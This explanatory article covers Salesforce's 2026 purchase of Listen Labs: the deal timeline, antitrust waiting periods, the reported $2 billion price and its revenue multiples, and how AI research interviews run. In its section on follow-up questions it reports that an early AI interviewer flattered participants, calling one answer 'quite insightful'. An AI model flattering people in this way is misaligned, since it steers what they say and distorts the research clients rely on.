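# Salesforce's purchase of Listen Labs, the AI customer-interview startup

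## The agreement and the two companies

Listen Labs, a San Francisco company, makes customer-research software. Its AI agents recruit participants, interview them and summarize the answers, and the company also sells simulations of how customers would respond. On September 29, 2026, Salesforce, a far larger maker of business software, signed a definitive agreement to buy Listen Labs, and it completed the purchase on November 2. Neither company announced a price, but reports of earlier talks put it at about $2 billion.

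Both dates come from Salesforce (2026), which announced the agreement on September 29 and later added a note to the same page recording the completion. Some accounts place the deal in October because much of the coverage appeared on October 1, two days after Salesforce signed.

### Talks, agreement and closing

The talks, the agreement and the closing in a company's sale each bind the two sides to something different, but reporters often treat them as one event.

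During acquisition talks, the buyer examines the business and the two sides negotiate price and terms. Either can still walk away, even if they have signed a confidentiality agreement or the seller has promised to deal with nobody else for some weeks. The talks between Salesforce and Listen Labs became public in the second week of September through a Business Insider report. Asianet Newsable's *CRM Stock Dips 2%*, which relayed that report on September 9, noted that the companies had reached no final agreement and that the terms could still change or the talks collapse. A day later, The Next Web's *Salesforce closes Fin and eyes $2bn Listen Labs, Business Insider reports* included the same caution. The $2 billion figure dates from these talks.

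A definitive agreement is a binding contract to buy a company that the parties sign before completing the purchase. It sets the price, or a formula for it, and obliges the buyer to pay and the sellers to transfer the company once certain conditions are met. If either side backs out on grounds the contract does not allow, the other can sue for breach. Such contracts usually also restrict the seller until the purchase closes, for example by barring it from seeking other buyers. Salesforce did not set out these terms in its announcement of the Listen Labs purchase, but it did forecast when the purchase would close and name regulatory clearance as a condition.

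Signing the agreement did not transfer ownership, so Listen Labs was still a separate company through October. On October 27, six days before the closing, it launched a product called Listen Twins under its own name. The press release gave a Listen Labs press contact, listed co-founder Alfred Wahlforss as chief executive, and did not mention Salesforce.

A purchase closes when the buyer pays and takes ownership. Until then, a signed deal can still fail. When Salesforce agreed to buy the marketing-software company Qualified, it warned investors that the purchase might close late or not at all, a standard caution in such announcements.

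On Tuesday, September 29, Salesforce agreed to buy Listen Labs but did not disclose a price. *Listen Labs buy could be just the start in consumer research* (Metinko, 2026) gives the price as a reported $2 billion. That figure first appeared during the talks, almost three weeks before the agreement, so the two companies could have settled on a different price.

### Regulatory clearance

Salesforce said in its announcement that the closing was subject to "customary closing conditions", including any required regulatory clearance. Under such a condition, neither party has to complete the purchase if an authority forbids it. Salesforce did not specify in the announcement which authorities had to clear the purchase.

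Under the US *Hart-Scott-Rodino Act*, a buyer cannot acquire another company's shares or assets above a minimum value until both companies have notified the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice and a waiting period has expired. A purchase near the reported $2 billion is well above that minimum. The two agencies, which enforce federal antitrust law, examine whether the purchase would harm competition, not whether the product works or the price is sensible.

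The waiting period is usually 30 days, according to an introductory guide by the FTC (2024). It is 15 days for cash tender offers, in which a buyer offers cash directly to shareholders, and for certain sales out of bankruptcy. Nothing suggests that either exception applied to Listen Labs. During the wait, the agencies carry out a preliminary review. If they take no action before the period ends, the companies may close the deal. The agencies may also end the period early, and the FTC publishes daily updates of the deals for which they do so. Or they may ask for more documents and data, which antitrust lawyers call a second request. The agency then ordinarily has another 30 days after the companies have substantially complied, according to the FTC's *Reporter Resources*.

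The purchase of Listen Labs closed 34 days after the signing. That barely leaves room for a 30-day wait, which starts when the companies file their notifications, not when they sign the contract. The Act also extends a period that would end on a weekend to the next business day. If both companies had filed on Wednesday, September 30, the wait would have ended on Friday, October 30, in time for a closing on Monday, November 2. If they had filed one day later, the thirtieth day would have been a Saturday, and the wait would have lasted until the end of November 2, too late for a closing that day.

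So, if the purchase needed a US filing, either the companies filed by September 30 or the agencies cut the wait short. Both are plausible, because companies can file based on a letter of intent, before they have a definitive agreement, and the agencies regularly grant early terminations, which the FTC lists in *Granting of Requests for Early Termination of the Waiting Period* (2025). A second request is very unlikely, since gathering the documents and waiting again would have taken the companies well past November 2. These conclusions are inferred from the dates, because the notification process is confidential by law and the FTC makes only early terminations public.

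Salesforce's acquisitions sometimes need approval abroad as well as in the United States. Australia's regulator refused to waive its review of the Qualified purchase, then approved the purchase in March, according to MLex's *Salesforce-Qualified merger cleared in Australia following January's waiver refusal* (2026). The regulator also had to approve the purchase of Fin, a customer-service AI company formerly named Intercom, according to MLex's *Salesforce's bid for Intercom receives regulatory approval in Australia*.

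Those two purchases took much longer to close than the Listen Labs deal did. The dates for Fin come from *Salesforce in its $3.6 billion acquisition of Fin (formerly Intercom)* (2026), a notice by Salesforce's law firm, Wachtell Lipton, and from Salesforce's closing announcement (2026). The dates for Qualified come from Salesforce (2025), and those for Cimulate, a commerce-software startup, from Salesforce (2026).

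| Company bought | Agreement announced | Closing | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cimulate | February 10, 2026 | March 3, 2026 | 21 |
| Listen Labs | September 29, 2026 | November 2, 2026 | 34 |
| Fin | June 15, 2026 | September 10, 2026 | 87 |
| Qualified | December 17, 2025 | April 1, 2026 | 105 |

Fin cost about $3.6 billion and still closed faster than Qualified, so price alone does not explain how long each purchase took to close. Australia approved the Qualified purchase only about two weeks before it closed, so the foreign review may have determined the closing date. Cimulate closed in less than 30 days, so its purchase either fell outside the US waiting-period rules, received early termination or began its wait before the announcement.

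Salesforce had forecast that the Listen Labs purchase would close in the fourth quarter of its fiscal year 2027. Salesforce (2026) reported results for a third quarter that ended on October 31, 2026, so the fourth began on Sunday, November 1, and runs to the end of January 2027. The purchase closed on the first working day of the fourth quarter, so the third-quarter results include no revenue from Listen Labs. Such forecasts are inexact. Mint's *Salesforce to acquire AI customer service platform Fin for $3.6 billion* gave the same fourth quarter as the expected closing time for the Fin purchase, which closed in the third.

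### Salesforce

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which it delivers over the internet. A CRM system is essentially a record of a company's customers, shared by its sales, support and marketing staff. It shows who the customers are, what they have bought, who last spoke to them and what they complained about. Salesforce divides its software into products that it calls clouds. Sales Cloud is for sales staff, Service Cloud handles questions and complaints from existing customers, and Marketing Cloud runs campaigns and personalizes messages to customers. According to the announcement, Listen Labs would complement Service Cloud and Marketing Cloud.

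Salesforce is much larger than Listen Labs. Its revenue was $11.6 billion in the quarter that ended on October 31, and it expects more than $46 billion for the full fiscal year. It had over 80,000 employees at the end of January 2026, according to Mint, while Listen Labs said in October that it had a team of 130.

Since 2024 Salesforce has also sold Agentforce, a platform on which companies set up AI agents to do work such as answering customers' questions. Mint put Agentforce's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions, at $1.2 billion in the first quarter of fiscal 2027, more than triple the figure a year earlier. When Salesforce announced in October that it was also buying Braze, a customer-engagement company, it presented Agentforce as one of four layers of its product range. Two of the others are Data 360, which brings together a company's data about its customers,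 and Customer 360, which contains Marketing Cloud. Agents need information about the customers they deal with, and the Listen Labs announcement described interview findings as "context for agents" as well as advice for human decision-makers.

Salesforce has grown by acquisition for most of its history. Its largest purchase, the workplace messaging service Slack, cost more than $27 billion and closed in 2021. After a quieter period, it agreed in May 2025 to buy Informatica, a data-management company, for about $8 billion, and its deals have since become more frequent. In the autumn of 2026 alone, it agreed to buy Braze, for about $5.66 billion, and Cresta, which makes voice AI. At the reported $2 billion, Listen Labs is a mid-sized purchase by Salesforce's standards.

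### Listen Labs

Alfred Wahlforss and Florian Juengermann met at Harvard and founded Listen Labs in September 2023, according to Contrary Research's company profile, *Listen Labs*. Wahlforss became chief executive and Juengermann became chief technology officer.

Before Listen Labs, Wahlforss and Juengermann built a consumer app, BeFake, which went viral and then lost many of its new users. Usage data can show when people stop opening an app, but seldom why. A survey can cover only the reasons its author has already thought of. Interviews can turn up unexpected reasons, but each one takes up an interviewer's time. Wahlforss and Juengermann built an AI interviewer to ask BeFake's users why they had stopped using the app. The interviewer was software built on a language model that asks open questions and chooses its follow-ups from the answers. They made it for their own use, and it became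 the basis of Listen Labs.

Listen Labs took about a year and a half to bring its product to market. According to PYMNTS's *Salesforce Eyes $2 Billion Acquisition of AI-Powered Platform Listen Labs*, the company said when announcing a funding round in January 2026 that it had launched nine months earlier, which puts the launch in April 2025. Listen Labs was three years old when Salesforce signed the agreement, but its product had been on sale for only about 17 months.

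Listen Labs says it interviewed more than a million people in its first nine months on the market. By late October 2026 it reported more than two million interviews. If accurate, these rounded figures suggest that the second million took about as long as the first. Its named customers have included Microsoft, Anthropic, the restaurant chain Sweetgreen and the clothing brand Chubbies. It had raised $100 million, including one round led by Sequoia Capital and a later one led by Ribbit Capital.

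Large companies have long paid research agencies and consultants to recruit customers, interview them and write up the results, and Listen Labs set out to take over that business. In *Partnering with Listen Labs*, Sequoia Capital put the yearly spending of Fortune 500 companies on such work at tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars, and argued that Listen Labs could do it better, sooner and at much lower cost. Sequoia was explaining its own investment, so the comparison reflects what it expected from the company rather than measured results.

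The Listen Labs team is now part of Salesforce's AI Labs, the unit whose president, Aman Naimat, spoke for Salesforce in the September announcement. Fin joined the same unit after its own acquisition closed. The announcement identified Wahlforss as chief executive and co-founder of Listen Labs and quoted him on what the companies would do together, but it gave neither him nor Juengermann a title at Salesforce. On the December 2 earnings call, a month after the Listen Labs deal closed, Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, discussed Listen Labs' products alongside those of Qualified and Fin, as MarketBeat's *What Salesforce (CRM) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* reports.

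## The reported price and what it implies

The $2 billion figure comes from a Business Insider report by Katie Roof and Ben Bergman, published on September 9, 2026. They cited unnamed sources, according to PYMNTS, and neither company answered their requests for comment. The same day, Marina Temkin reported in TechCrunch that unnamed sources put Listen Labs' annualized revenue at about $30 million. Annualized revenue is current revenue scaled up to a full year, so $2.5 million in one month is $30 million annualized.

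Most later coverage of the price goes back to those two reports. The Next Web relayed both and said it had not independently verified the talks. *Salesforce vill köpa svenskens AI-bolag för 19 miljarder*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS, gives the same two figures and credits TechCrunch and another Swedish outlet, Breakit. The many articles that mention $2 billion are therefore not separate confirmations. People close to a sale can also have an interest in what the press reports. A seller, for instance, may hope that a high number will attract other buyers. Nothing public shows who talked to Business Insider, or why.

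### Valuation, reported price and price paid

When investors buy new shares in a private company, they set its valuation by multiplying the price of one new share by the total number of shares. In January 2026, investors valued Listen Labs at $500 million but paid only $69 million, for between 12% and 14% of the company, depending on whether the valuation includes the new money. The calculation treats all shares as equal, although startup investors usually get preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything.

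A reported price is a figure that someone gave a journalist, and the terms may change before the deal is signed. Even if they do not, it can be unclear whether the figure includes items such as stock awards to retain staff or payments that depend on later results.

The final price of Listen Labs, meaning the amount the buyer hands over at closing, had not become public by early December. For Qualified, another company it bought, Salesforce disclosed a price of $1.2 billion, including $1.1 billion in cash, in its quarterly report for the period ended July 31, 2026, reproduced on opencapital.sh.

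Salesforce's next quarterly report, for the period ended October 31, could give a price. The purchase closed too late for that quarter's accounts, but US accounting rules require companies to describe later events in a note on "subsequent events" if they are large enough to matter to investors. In the July report, Salesforce gave separate paragraphs to Qualified and to two purchases that were still pending: Fin, for about $3.6 billion, and Contentful, whose software manages the content of websites and apps, for about $1.5 billion. Cimulate, the startup it had bought in March, did not get its own paragraph. A purchase near $2 billion would therefore probably get a paragraph and a price, while a much cheaper one might not. The next annual report, due in 2027, could also give a price. Salesforce filed this year's in early March.

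### The funding rounds

Listen Labs, then a team of 10, announced its first funding on April 23, 2025. It had raised $27 million in a seed round and a Series A, both led by Bryan Schreier of Sequoia Capital, Goldman (2025) reported in *This Sequoia-backed AI startup can run thousands of voice interviews at once*. Schreier had earlier invested in Qualtrics, a large survey-software company, and had long wanted to back a startup that would take on the market research industry, which Goldman valued at $40 billion.

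The $69 million Series B followed on January 14, 2026. Ribbit Capital led it, and Sequoia, Conviction, Pear VC and Evantic took part. Listen Labs (2026) did not mention a valuation in its press release, and the $500 million figure comes from press coverage.

About seven months later, Stephanie Palazzolo reported in The Information's *A Customer Feedback Startup Is in Talks For $125 Million Financing* that the company was raising again. One person with knowledge of the talks put the new round at $125 million and the valuation at around $1.5 billion, three times January's. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm with a large stake in the AI company Anthropic, was in talks to lead the round. According to TechCrunch, Listen Labs signed a term sheet for this round, its Series C, and then backed out.

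Neither Listen Labs nor Menlo has publicly explained why. The Next Web and other outlets infer from the timing that Salesforce's approach was the reason, which is plausible given the financial terms. In the Series C, existing shareholders would have given up about 8% of the company and kept the rest as shares they could not easily sell. In a sale at $2 billion, the investors who put in $69 million in January would have received roughly $276 million, four times their money in less than a year.

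### Walking away from a term sheet

A term sheet is a short document that sets out the terms of a planned investment, such as the amount, the valuation and the investor's rights. Most of it is not binding, except usually for confidentiality and an exclusivity period, often of several weeks, in which the company may not look for other investors. After both sides sign, the investor examines the company's accounts and contracts while lawyers draft the full agreements, and the investor pays only when this process is complete. Listen Labs left the deal after signing the term sheet but before receiving the money. Its term sheet is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it contained an exclusivity clause or whether such a clause would have covered a sale of the whole company.

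Venture capitalists told TechCrunch that backing out of a signed term sheet is unusual and frowned upon. A lead investor pays lawyers, sets aside part of its fund and may turn down a competing startup, since venture firms generally avoid backing two rivals. Other investors then commit money based on the lead's terms. If the company backs out, the investors have wasted that effort, even though their signed offer at $1.5 billion helped the founders show a buyer that they could refuse anything lower.

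The law offers little remedy when founders walk away, so investors rely on reputation. Under30CEO's *Term Sheet Lessons*, a guide for young founders, describes damage to reputation as the real means of enforcement. Founders who walk away from one investor may find the next one wary. That threat is weaker against founders who sell their company, because they no longer need to raise money for it, although Wahlforss and Juengermann might want to raise money for a later company.

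### The multiples

A revenue multiple is a company's price or valuation divided by its annual or annualized revenue. At a price of $2 billion and revenue of $30 million, the multiple for Listen Labs is about 67. At the $1.5 billion valuation of the abandoned round, it is 50. Listen Labs described its January annualized revenue only as "8-figure", which means at least $10 million, so the multiple at the $500 million valuation was 50 or less.

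| Company and occasion | Price or valuation | Revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listen Labs, January 2026 round | $500 million | at least $10 million | 50 at most |
| Listen Labs, abandoned round | $1.5 billion | about $30 million | 50 |
| Listen Labs, reported purchase price | $2 billion | about $30 million | 67 |
| Simile, July 2026 round | $2 billion | about $10 million | 200 |
| Fin and Contentful together | $5.1 billion | $480 million to $800 million | 6 to 11 |
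| Salesforce, December 2, 2026 | $155 billion | $46.3 billion | 3.4 |

The "67 times" figure looks more precise than it is, because the price and the revenue are both rounded estimates. If revenue were actually $25 million, the multiple would be 80, and at $35 million it would be 57.

Simile, a rival that uses AI to predict people's behavior instead of interviewing them, raised $200 million in July at a valuation of $2 billion. TechCrunch reported that Listen Labs had roughly three times Simile's revenue, which implies that Simile's revenue was about $10 million and its valuation about 200 times that. Because the revenue is so small, an error of $2 million either way would change the multiple to about 170 or 250.

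Salesforce has not published Fin's revenue, but one of its forecasts allows a rough estimate for Fin and Contentful combined. When it reported its second-quarter results, Salesforce raised its revenue forecast for the fiscal year by $200 million because of the two purchases. It expected both to close by the end of October, and its fiscal year ends in January, so the $200 million covers three to five months of sales, or $480 million to $800 million a year. The two companies cost about $5.1 billion together, which is 6 to 11 times their annual revenue. The split of revenue between them is unknown, but even if Fin accounted for only a third, its multiple would be about 14 to 23, far below 67.

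At its December 2 closing price, Salesforce was worth about 3.4 times its forecast revenue for the year. The shares closed at $192.37 that day, before the company released its third-quarter results, according to AskTraders' *Salesforce Beats Q3 Estimates but Stock Plunges After Hours*. In those results, Salesforce forecast about $46.3 billion of revenue for the year and about 807 million diluted shares for the current quarter, a count that includes shares it expects to issue to staff. Multiplying the share price by that count gives a market value of about $155 billion.

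That simple multiple leaves out debt and cash. Salesforce had $39.3 billion of long-term debt, and at the end of July it held about $11 billion in cash and marketable securities. Adding the debt and subtracting the cash raises the multiple to about 4. Salesforce's share price also fell more than 9% in after-hours trading once the results were out, which would bring the simple multiple down to about 3.

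Comparing Listen Labs with Salesforce on these terms makes Listen Labs look cheaper than it is. Annualized revenue is nearly the same as the past year's revenue for a large company growing 11% or 12% a year, but far higher for a fast-growing startup. If Listen Labs' annualized revenue rose smoothly from $10 million in mid-January to $30 million in early September, the company would have earned only about $12 million in those eight months. The multiple based on its actual revenue over the previous year would then be well above 100.

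### How much growth the price requires

Buyers pay high multiples for young companies because they expect revenue to grow, so the gap between a multiple of 67 and Salesforce's own 3.4 does not by itself show that Salesforce overpaid. It can be used to estimate the growth needed to justify the price. At Salesforce's multiple, Listen Labs would need about $600 million of annual revenue to be worth $2 billion, or 20 times the estimated $30 million. If its revenue doubled every year, it would reach that level in a little over four years.

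Listen Labs would reach $600 million in annual revenue in less than three years if its revenue tripled each year, but it would need more than seven years if revenue grew by half each year.

If Listen Labs doubled its revenue every year for four years, Salesforce would only break even on the $2 billion, which it could have used in other ways, such as repaying debt or buying back shares. For Salesforce to earn 10% a year on that money, Listen Labs would have to double its revenue every year for five years, to nearly $1 billion.

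This calculation assumes that a dollar of revenue at Listen Labs is worth as much as a dollar at Salesforce. Salesforce kept 22.8% of its third-quarter revenue as operating profit. Listen Labs has not published its profits or losses, and it has costs that most software companies do not, notably payments to the people it interviews. If these costs take a large share of its revenue, it would need to sell more than $600 million a year to be worth the price.

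### The case that the price was too high

Before the deal, one person with experience negotiating sales to Salesforce told TechCrunch that the company might find 67 times revenue too high. The table supports that doubt, since by the rough estimate above, Salesforce had paid 6 to 11 times revenue for two established software companies weeks earlier.

Listen Labs' growth, though fast, also appears to have slowed. In January, the company announced that its annualized revenue had risen fifteenfold in nine months, or doubled about every ten weeks, to at least $10 million. TechCrunch's sources put it at $30 million by September, which is at most a tripling in eight months, or one doubling every five months. Startups commonly slow down as they grow, because a fifteenfold rise is much easier from a base below $1 million than from $10 million. But a buyer who relied on the January rate would have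 expected far more revenue by September. The slowdown is likely but not certain, because the January figures come from the company's own announcement and the September figure is an anonymous estimate.

Listen Labs also has only 17 months of sales, so few customers can have renewed a yearly contract more than once. Some may have bought a few studies out of curiosity. The company has not published how many customers renew or how much they spend in their second year. Those numbers matter more than current revenue because the price depends on years of future growth.

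The product may also have been easy to copy. Goldman described a company of 10 people that used a variety of AI models, and Juengermann told her that its product had not been possible before GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Competitors could use GPT-4 too, and a company with Salesforce's engineers could have tried to build an interviewer for much less than $2 billion. It would still have had to find customers and participants, and outsiders cannot check how much those are worth.

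The stock market reaction is little help in judging the price. Salesforce shares fell about 2% on the day of the Business Insider report, according to Asianet Newsable. At the early December share price, 2% of Salesforce's market value is about $3 billion, which is more than the whole reported price. Even if investors thought Listen Labs was worthless, the purchase alone would not justify a fall that large, so other news or ordinary daily movement must explain at least part of it.

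### The case for the price

Growth is again the first argument, and some public evidence supports it. If annualized revenue tripled in the eight months since January, even that slower pace would take Listen Labs from $30 million to $600 million in under two years. No company can count on keeping up such a pace, but the price does not require it. Doubling every year would be a clear slowdown from a tripling in eight months. If annualized revenue was already $20 million in January, however, it grew by only half in those eight months, and the company would have to keep up that pace to double every year. Listen Labs has described the January figure only as having eight digits, so it is unclear how much growth would have to continue.

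Competition for such companies is a second argument for the price. The best evidence is Menlo's signed term sheet, which shows that an experienced investor was ready to invest at a $1.5 billion valuation. The reported purchase price is a third higher, but buyers normally pay more for control of a company than investors pay for a small stake. Several unnamed venture capitalists, some of whom may own shares in similar startups, told TechCrunch that they expected Listen Labs to raise money at $2 billion or more if the Salesforce talks failed. Metinko suggested that older research firms such as Nielsen and Kantar might soon take an interest in the field, but no public report names another bidder for Listen Labs.

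Simile's funding round is weaker evidence than it looks, because investors buying a tenth of a company can sensibly accept a valuation that would be reckless to pay for the whole. The round valued Simile at 200 times revenue, which makes Listen Labs' multiple of 67 seem cheap, and Under30CEO argues that it raised the price Listen Labs could ask. But Simile's investors risked only $200 million at a $2 billion valuation. If they hold the usual preferred shares, they can still recover their money even if Simile is one day sold for $300 million. Salesforce bought all of Listen Labs and has no such protection.

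Part of the price may have been for the staff. Dagens PS put the workforce at about 93 in September, and Listen Labs said it was 130 in October. A $2 billion price would be $15 million to $22 million per person. Staff can explain such a price only if a few of them are exceptionally valuable, or if the team is worth much more together than apart. Benioff credited Salesforce's recent acquisitions with bringing in "generational talent", but he was speaking of them in general. It is not public whether the founders and senior engineers must stay for some years to receive their full payment.

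The remaining argument is that Listen Labs is worth more inside Salesforce than on its own, because Salesforce can sell Listen Labs' products to many more customers. The $600 million of revenue that would justify the price is only about 1.3% of the revenue Salesforce expects this year. In January, Listen Labs had hundreds of customers, while Fin brought more than 30,000 with it. If Listen Labs had 300 customers in September, they each spent an average of about $100,000 a year. At that rate, it would need 6,000 customers to reach $600 million. Salesforce's sales force could plausibly reach that total, but many of Fin's customers are probably too small to spend $100,000 a year on interviews.

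Salesforce's accounts show that it has paid for this kind of expected benefit before. When one company buys another for more than the fair value of its net assets, it records the excess as goodwill. Of the $1.2 billion it paid for Qualified, Salesforce recorded $954 million, about 80%, as goodwill, which it attributed mainly to the workforce and to "expanded market opportunities". It valued the technology and customer relationships at about $290 million. The goodwill figure reflects what Salesforce paid for the benefits it expected, so it can't show whether those benefits materialized.

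There is little public evidence on this last premise for Listen Labs. Salesforce has published no sales target for Listen Labs' products and no estimate of what they will add to Agentforce. Agentforce's sales may also become harder for outsiders to follow. Salesforce left the platform's annual recurring revenue out of its December results after disclosing it in each of the previous four quarters, The Business Times' *Salesforce gives outlook that misses estimates, fuelling malaise* (2026) reported. The company now plans to publish the figure only when it reaches certain milestones.

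## How an AI interview works

An AI interview is a research conversation in which software questions one person and follows up on the answers. Listen Labs' clients buy interviews in batches, called studies, to find out what a group of people thinks of a product, brand or advertisement. The software can interview hundreds of participants separately at the same time.

In a fixed survey, the author writes every question in advance and usually supplies a list of answers. Some surveys skip questions based on earlier answers, but only in ways the author has planned. A human interviewer can follow up on anything and can drop the plan if a participant brings up something more important. Rao (2026), Listen Labs' head of growth, concedes in the guide *How AI Moderates Research Interviews* that humans are better at research in which the interviewer may have to abandon the plan.

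Much of a focus group's value comes from participants responding to each other, according to *Developing topic guides*, advice from Camden Council in London. AI interviews lack this interaction because participants don't hear each other.

People also use "AI interview" for automated job interviews, in which a computer questions applicants and an employer uses their answers to decide whom to hire. A research study has no right answers, and the client wants to learn about the group rather than pick individuals from it. Customer-service chatbots, such as those made by Fin, answer customers' questions instead of asking them.

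### From the client's question to an interview plan

Suppose a headphone maker has two video ads and wants to know which appeals more to young women who work in technology. In the office ad, a male colleague explains the headphones to a female engineer, who puts them on to shut out the noise. In the trail ad, a woman runs through a forest at dawn. The company, the ads and the results below are invented, but the steps follow Listen Labs' documentation.

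The client starts with a written brief. Listen Labs' *Study design 101* asks for the project's background, facts about the company, the aims of the study and any hypotheses the client wants to test. The software uses the brief to draft a discussion guide with screening and main interview questions, and it estimates how long each interview will take. The client can edit the guide directly or type instructions, such as a request to reorder the questions. The client can then take the interview as a participant would before launching it.

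Juengermann told Goldman that the AI needs a deep understanding of the client's business before it asks anything. In the headphone study, that could mean knowing the product's name, price and main competitors. The client could then, for example, tell the AI to ask why whenever a participant mentions a competitor.

The client also has to define "appeals" in the brief. A woman may remember one ad, enjoy the other and want to buy the headphones after neither. If the client does not specify which of these responses matters, the software can still draft a plausible guide, but the study may not measure what the marketing team wanted to know.

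Leading questions are a worse problem, because they can produce a clear but wrong result. "How inspiring did you find the runner?" assumes that she was inspiring. A human interviewer might notice the mistake after three conversations and reword the question, but Listen Labs' *Common AI-Moderated Research Questions* warns that an AI interviewer can ask hundreds of people the same question before anyone reads an answer. It also advises against asking two things at once, since participants tend to answer only one and the AI moves on.

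Wahlforss said in the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *Knowing What Your Customers Want, All the Time* that Listen Labs at first used unmodified language models to write the guides, and that frustrated clients came back with data they could not use. He said the company has since trained its system to follow good research practice. Listen Labs says an automatic check flags problems in a guide before launch.

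The client must also decide whether each woman sees one ad or both. Listen Labs' *Concept testing* offers either setting. If 60 women see one ad each, each ad gets only 30 reactions. If they all see both, each ad gets 60 reactions and the client gets a direct comparison, but the first ad can affect how they react to the second. Showing the ads in random order spreads that effect evenly across the two ads but doesn't remove it. Listen Labs can also limit a video to a single viewing, since people seldom rewind ads in ordinary life.

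### Screening and invitation

Clients can invite their own customers through a link or recruit from Listen Labs' panel, a pool of people who have agreed to take part in paid studies. Panel members give basic facts such as age and gender when they join, so Listen Labs can, for example, invite young women directly. It needs a screening question to find those who work in technology.

"Do you work in technology?" is a poor screening question, because anyone who wants the payment can guess the right answer. Listen Labs' *Screener questions* recommends hiding the qualifying answer in a list, so the client could ask which of ten industries a person works in. That question would still admit a receptionist at a software company and reject a programmer at a bank. The client has to decide which of these people it wants to interview, and may need to ask about both job and industry. Screening also depends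 on what people say about themselves, so it cannot by itself keep out fraudulent respondents.

The share of people who pass the screening is called the incidence rate. At a rate of 5%, 1,200 women must start the screening for the client to interview 60. Rarer groups take longer to find and cost more. Listen Labs' *Self-Serve Guide* gives rough times of up to one day for the general population, one to three days for a targeted group of consumers, and five to seven days or more for narrow professional groups.

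Listen Labs does not publish its prices, but Contrary Research, citing buyers' reports, put them at about $20,000 a year plus $300 to $400 per completed interview. It put the cost of a human-led interview in the United States at $800 to $1,500, including recruitment and analysis. On those figures, the large savings go to clients who run many interviews a year. For a client that ran no other study that year, 60 AI interviews would cost $38,000 to $44,000, against $48,000 to $90,000 for human-led ones. Twenty would cost $26,000 to $28,000, against $16,000 to $30,000, so the client would save little or nothing.

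### The spoken exchange

Wahlforss described the interview as essentially a Zoom call with the AI. The participant watches the ads and answers aloud, and speech-to-text software transcribes the answer. A language model uses the transcript and the guide to choose whether to follow up or go on to the next question, and text-to-speech software reads the model's response aloud. Listen Labs also shows the question on the screen, because people read faster than they listen.

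*InterviewPlayground* (2026) used much the same procedure to test five AI interviewers on three topics, with 450 people recruited through Listen Labs. The questions appeared on screen, and participants could also have them read aloud. Participants spoke their answers, and the interviewer received a transcript of each one before producing the next question. The interview continued until the AI ended it or 30 minutes had passed.

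Some newer models take in and produce speech directly, without a transcript. They can pick up how a person says something, but developers find it harder to build complex decisions into them, according to a workshop summarized by AI Engineer (2025), a conference organizer. Listen Labs mostly uses the chain of separate steps. Juengermann explained why in April 2026 on LangChain's *Max Agency*, a podcast about AI agents. ZenML's *Multi-Agent System for Interview Analysis and Report Generation at Scale* (2026) summarizes him as saying that direct speech models responded faster but were less capable than the best text models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus, and that Listen Labs cared more about good follow-up questions than about speed. The company chooses among several vendors' models by task, using smaller, faster ones where a client is waiting for a reply.

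A plain transcript loses tone of voice, so "Oh lovely, another runner" could be praise or sarcasm. Transcription software also mishears words, especially the names of new products, which are often what the client most wants to hear about. Listen Labs has a language model correct the transcript during the interview, using the study's context and terminology. This probably fixes more errors than it causes, but a model given those terms could also write the name of the client's product where the participant said something else.

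The software must also detect when someone has finished speaking. The interviewer in *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) treated more than four seconds of silence as the end of an answer, even if the participant was still thinking. In the voice version tested in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), the participant and the AI could interrupt each other. Juengermann said that Listen Labs deliberately avoids jumping in during pauses, even when a participant rambles.

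### Follow-up questions

The following exchange is invented. The participant, a 26-year-old software tester, has just watched both headphone ads, and the interviewer asks which one she is more likely to remember. "The running one, I guess," she says. "It looked nice." The interviewer asks what looked nice. She mentions the light and the music, then adds that she doesn't run and that the office ad was "a bit much". The interviewer asks what was a bit much. "The guy explaining the headphones to her," she says. "She's the engineer! I get that all week." The interviewer asks what, if anything, she would change. She says she would cut him, and that the office ad would then be the better one because it's basically her office.

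A fixed survey would have recorded that she preferred the trail ad, perhaps rating it four out of five and the office ad two. If the survey had a comment box, she might have typed "looked nice". The client would conclude from many such answers that it should drop the office ad. The interview gives the client a reason to cut one character instead, although she is only guessing that she would prefer the shorter version, which she hasn't seen.

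The useful answer depended on one follow-up, in which the interviewer repeated the respondent's words and let her explain them. If the interviewer had moved on after "It looked nice", the client would have learned no more than from the survey. Asking "Did you find him patronizing?" would have put the idea in her head.

Early AI interviewers often missed chances to follow up. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2024) compared five AI-led interviews with six led by humans. Both kinds of interviewer were told to follow up on surprising or unclear answers, and the AI accounted for 88% of the failures to do so. It also sometimes praised participants, telling one that their definition of politics was "quite insightful", which can encourage people to say more of what earned the praise. The sample was tiny and the models are now old. In a later comparison, *Can AI interview?* (Rogers and Carlsen, 2026),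 the AI asked more than twice as many questions per text interview as trained but non-expert humans. More questions are not necessarily better ones, and *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of research on AI voice interviewers, judged the quality of their follow-ups unclear.

Listen Labs lets the client set the number of follow-ups for each question: none, one, two to three, or only when an answer is short. Rao claims that AI interviews reach "5 to 7 levels of probing depth". He does not explain the figure, which may include planned questions as well as follow-ups, so the settings are a better guide to what a client gets.

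Listen Labs has also described its own test of whether the interviewer repeated questions and followed instructions. Wahlforss said the score rose from 20% in the early days to 85%. The company then wrote a harder test, which included skipping questions that were no longer relevant and understanding what participants did on their screens, and the score fell back to 20%. Outsiders cannot check these figures because the tests are proprietary.

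### Languages, screens and faces

Salesforce said in its September announcement that Listen Labs' agents can interview people in more than 120 languages. Listen Labs puts the number at more than 100 on its *AI Moderator* page. Neither figure measures how well the software interviews in each language. Goldman reported that Listen Labs interviewed customers of the design company Canva in dozens of languages and translated the results into English. A client who does this depends on translation for both the questions and the answers, and may not notice if a neutral question has become a leading one in Korean.

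Listen Labs can also record a participant's screen, which is more useful for testing apps and websites than for the headphone study. According to its *Desktop and mobile screensharing*, participants must give permission in every session, and the client can then watch the recording alongside the interview. Its *Visual Insights* describes a newer feature that lets the AI interviewer watch the shared screen live and ask about what the participant does there. If a participant says a checkout page is easy but clicks the wrong button three times, the software can flag the contradiction.

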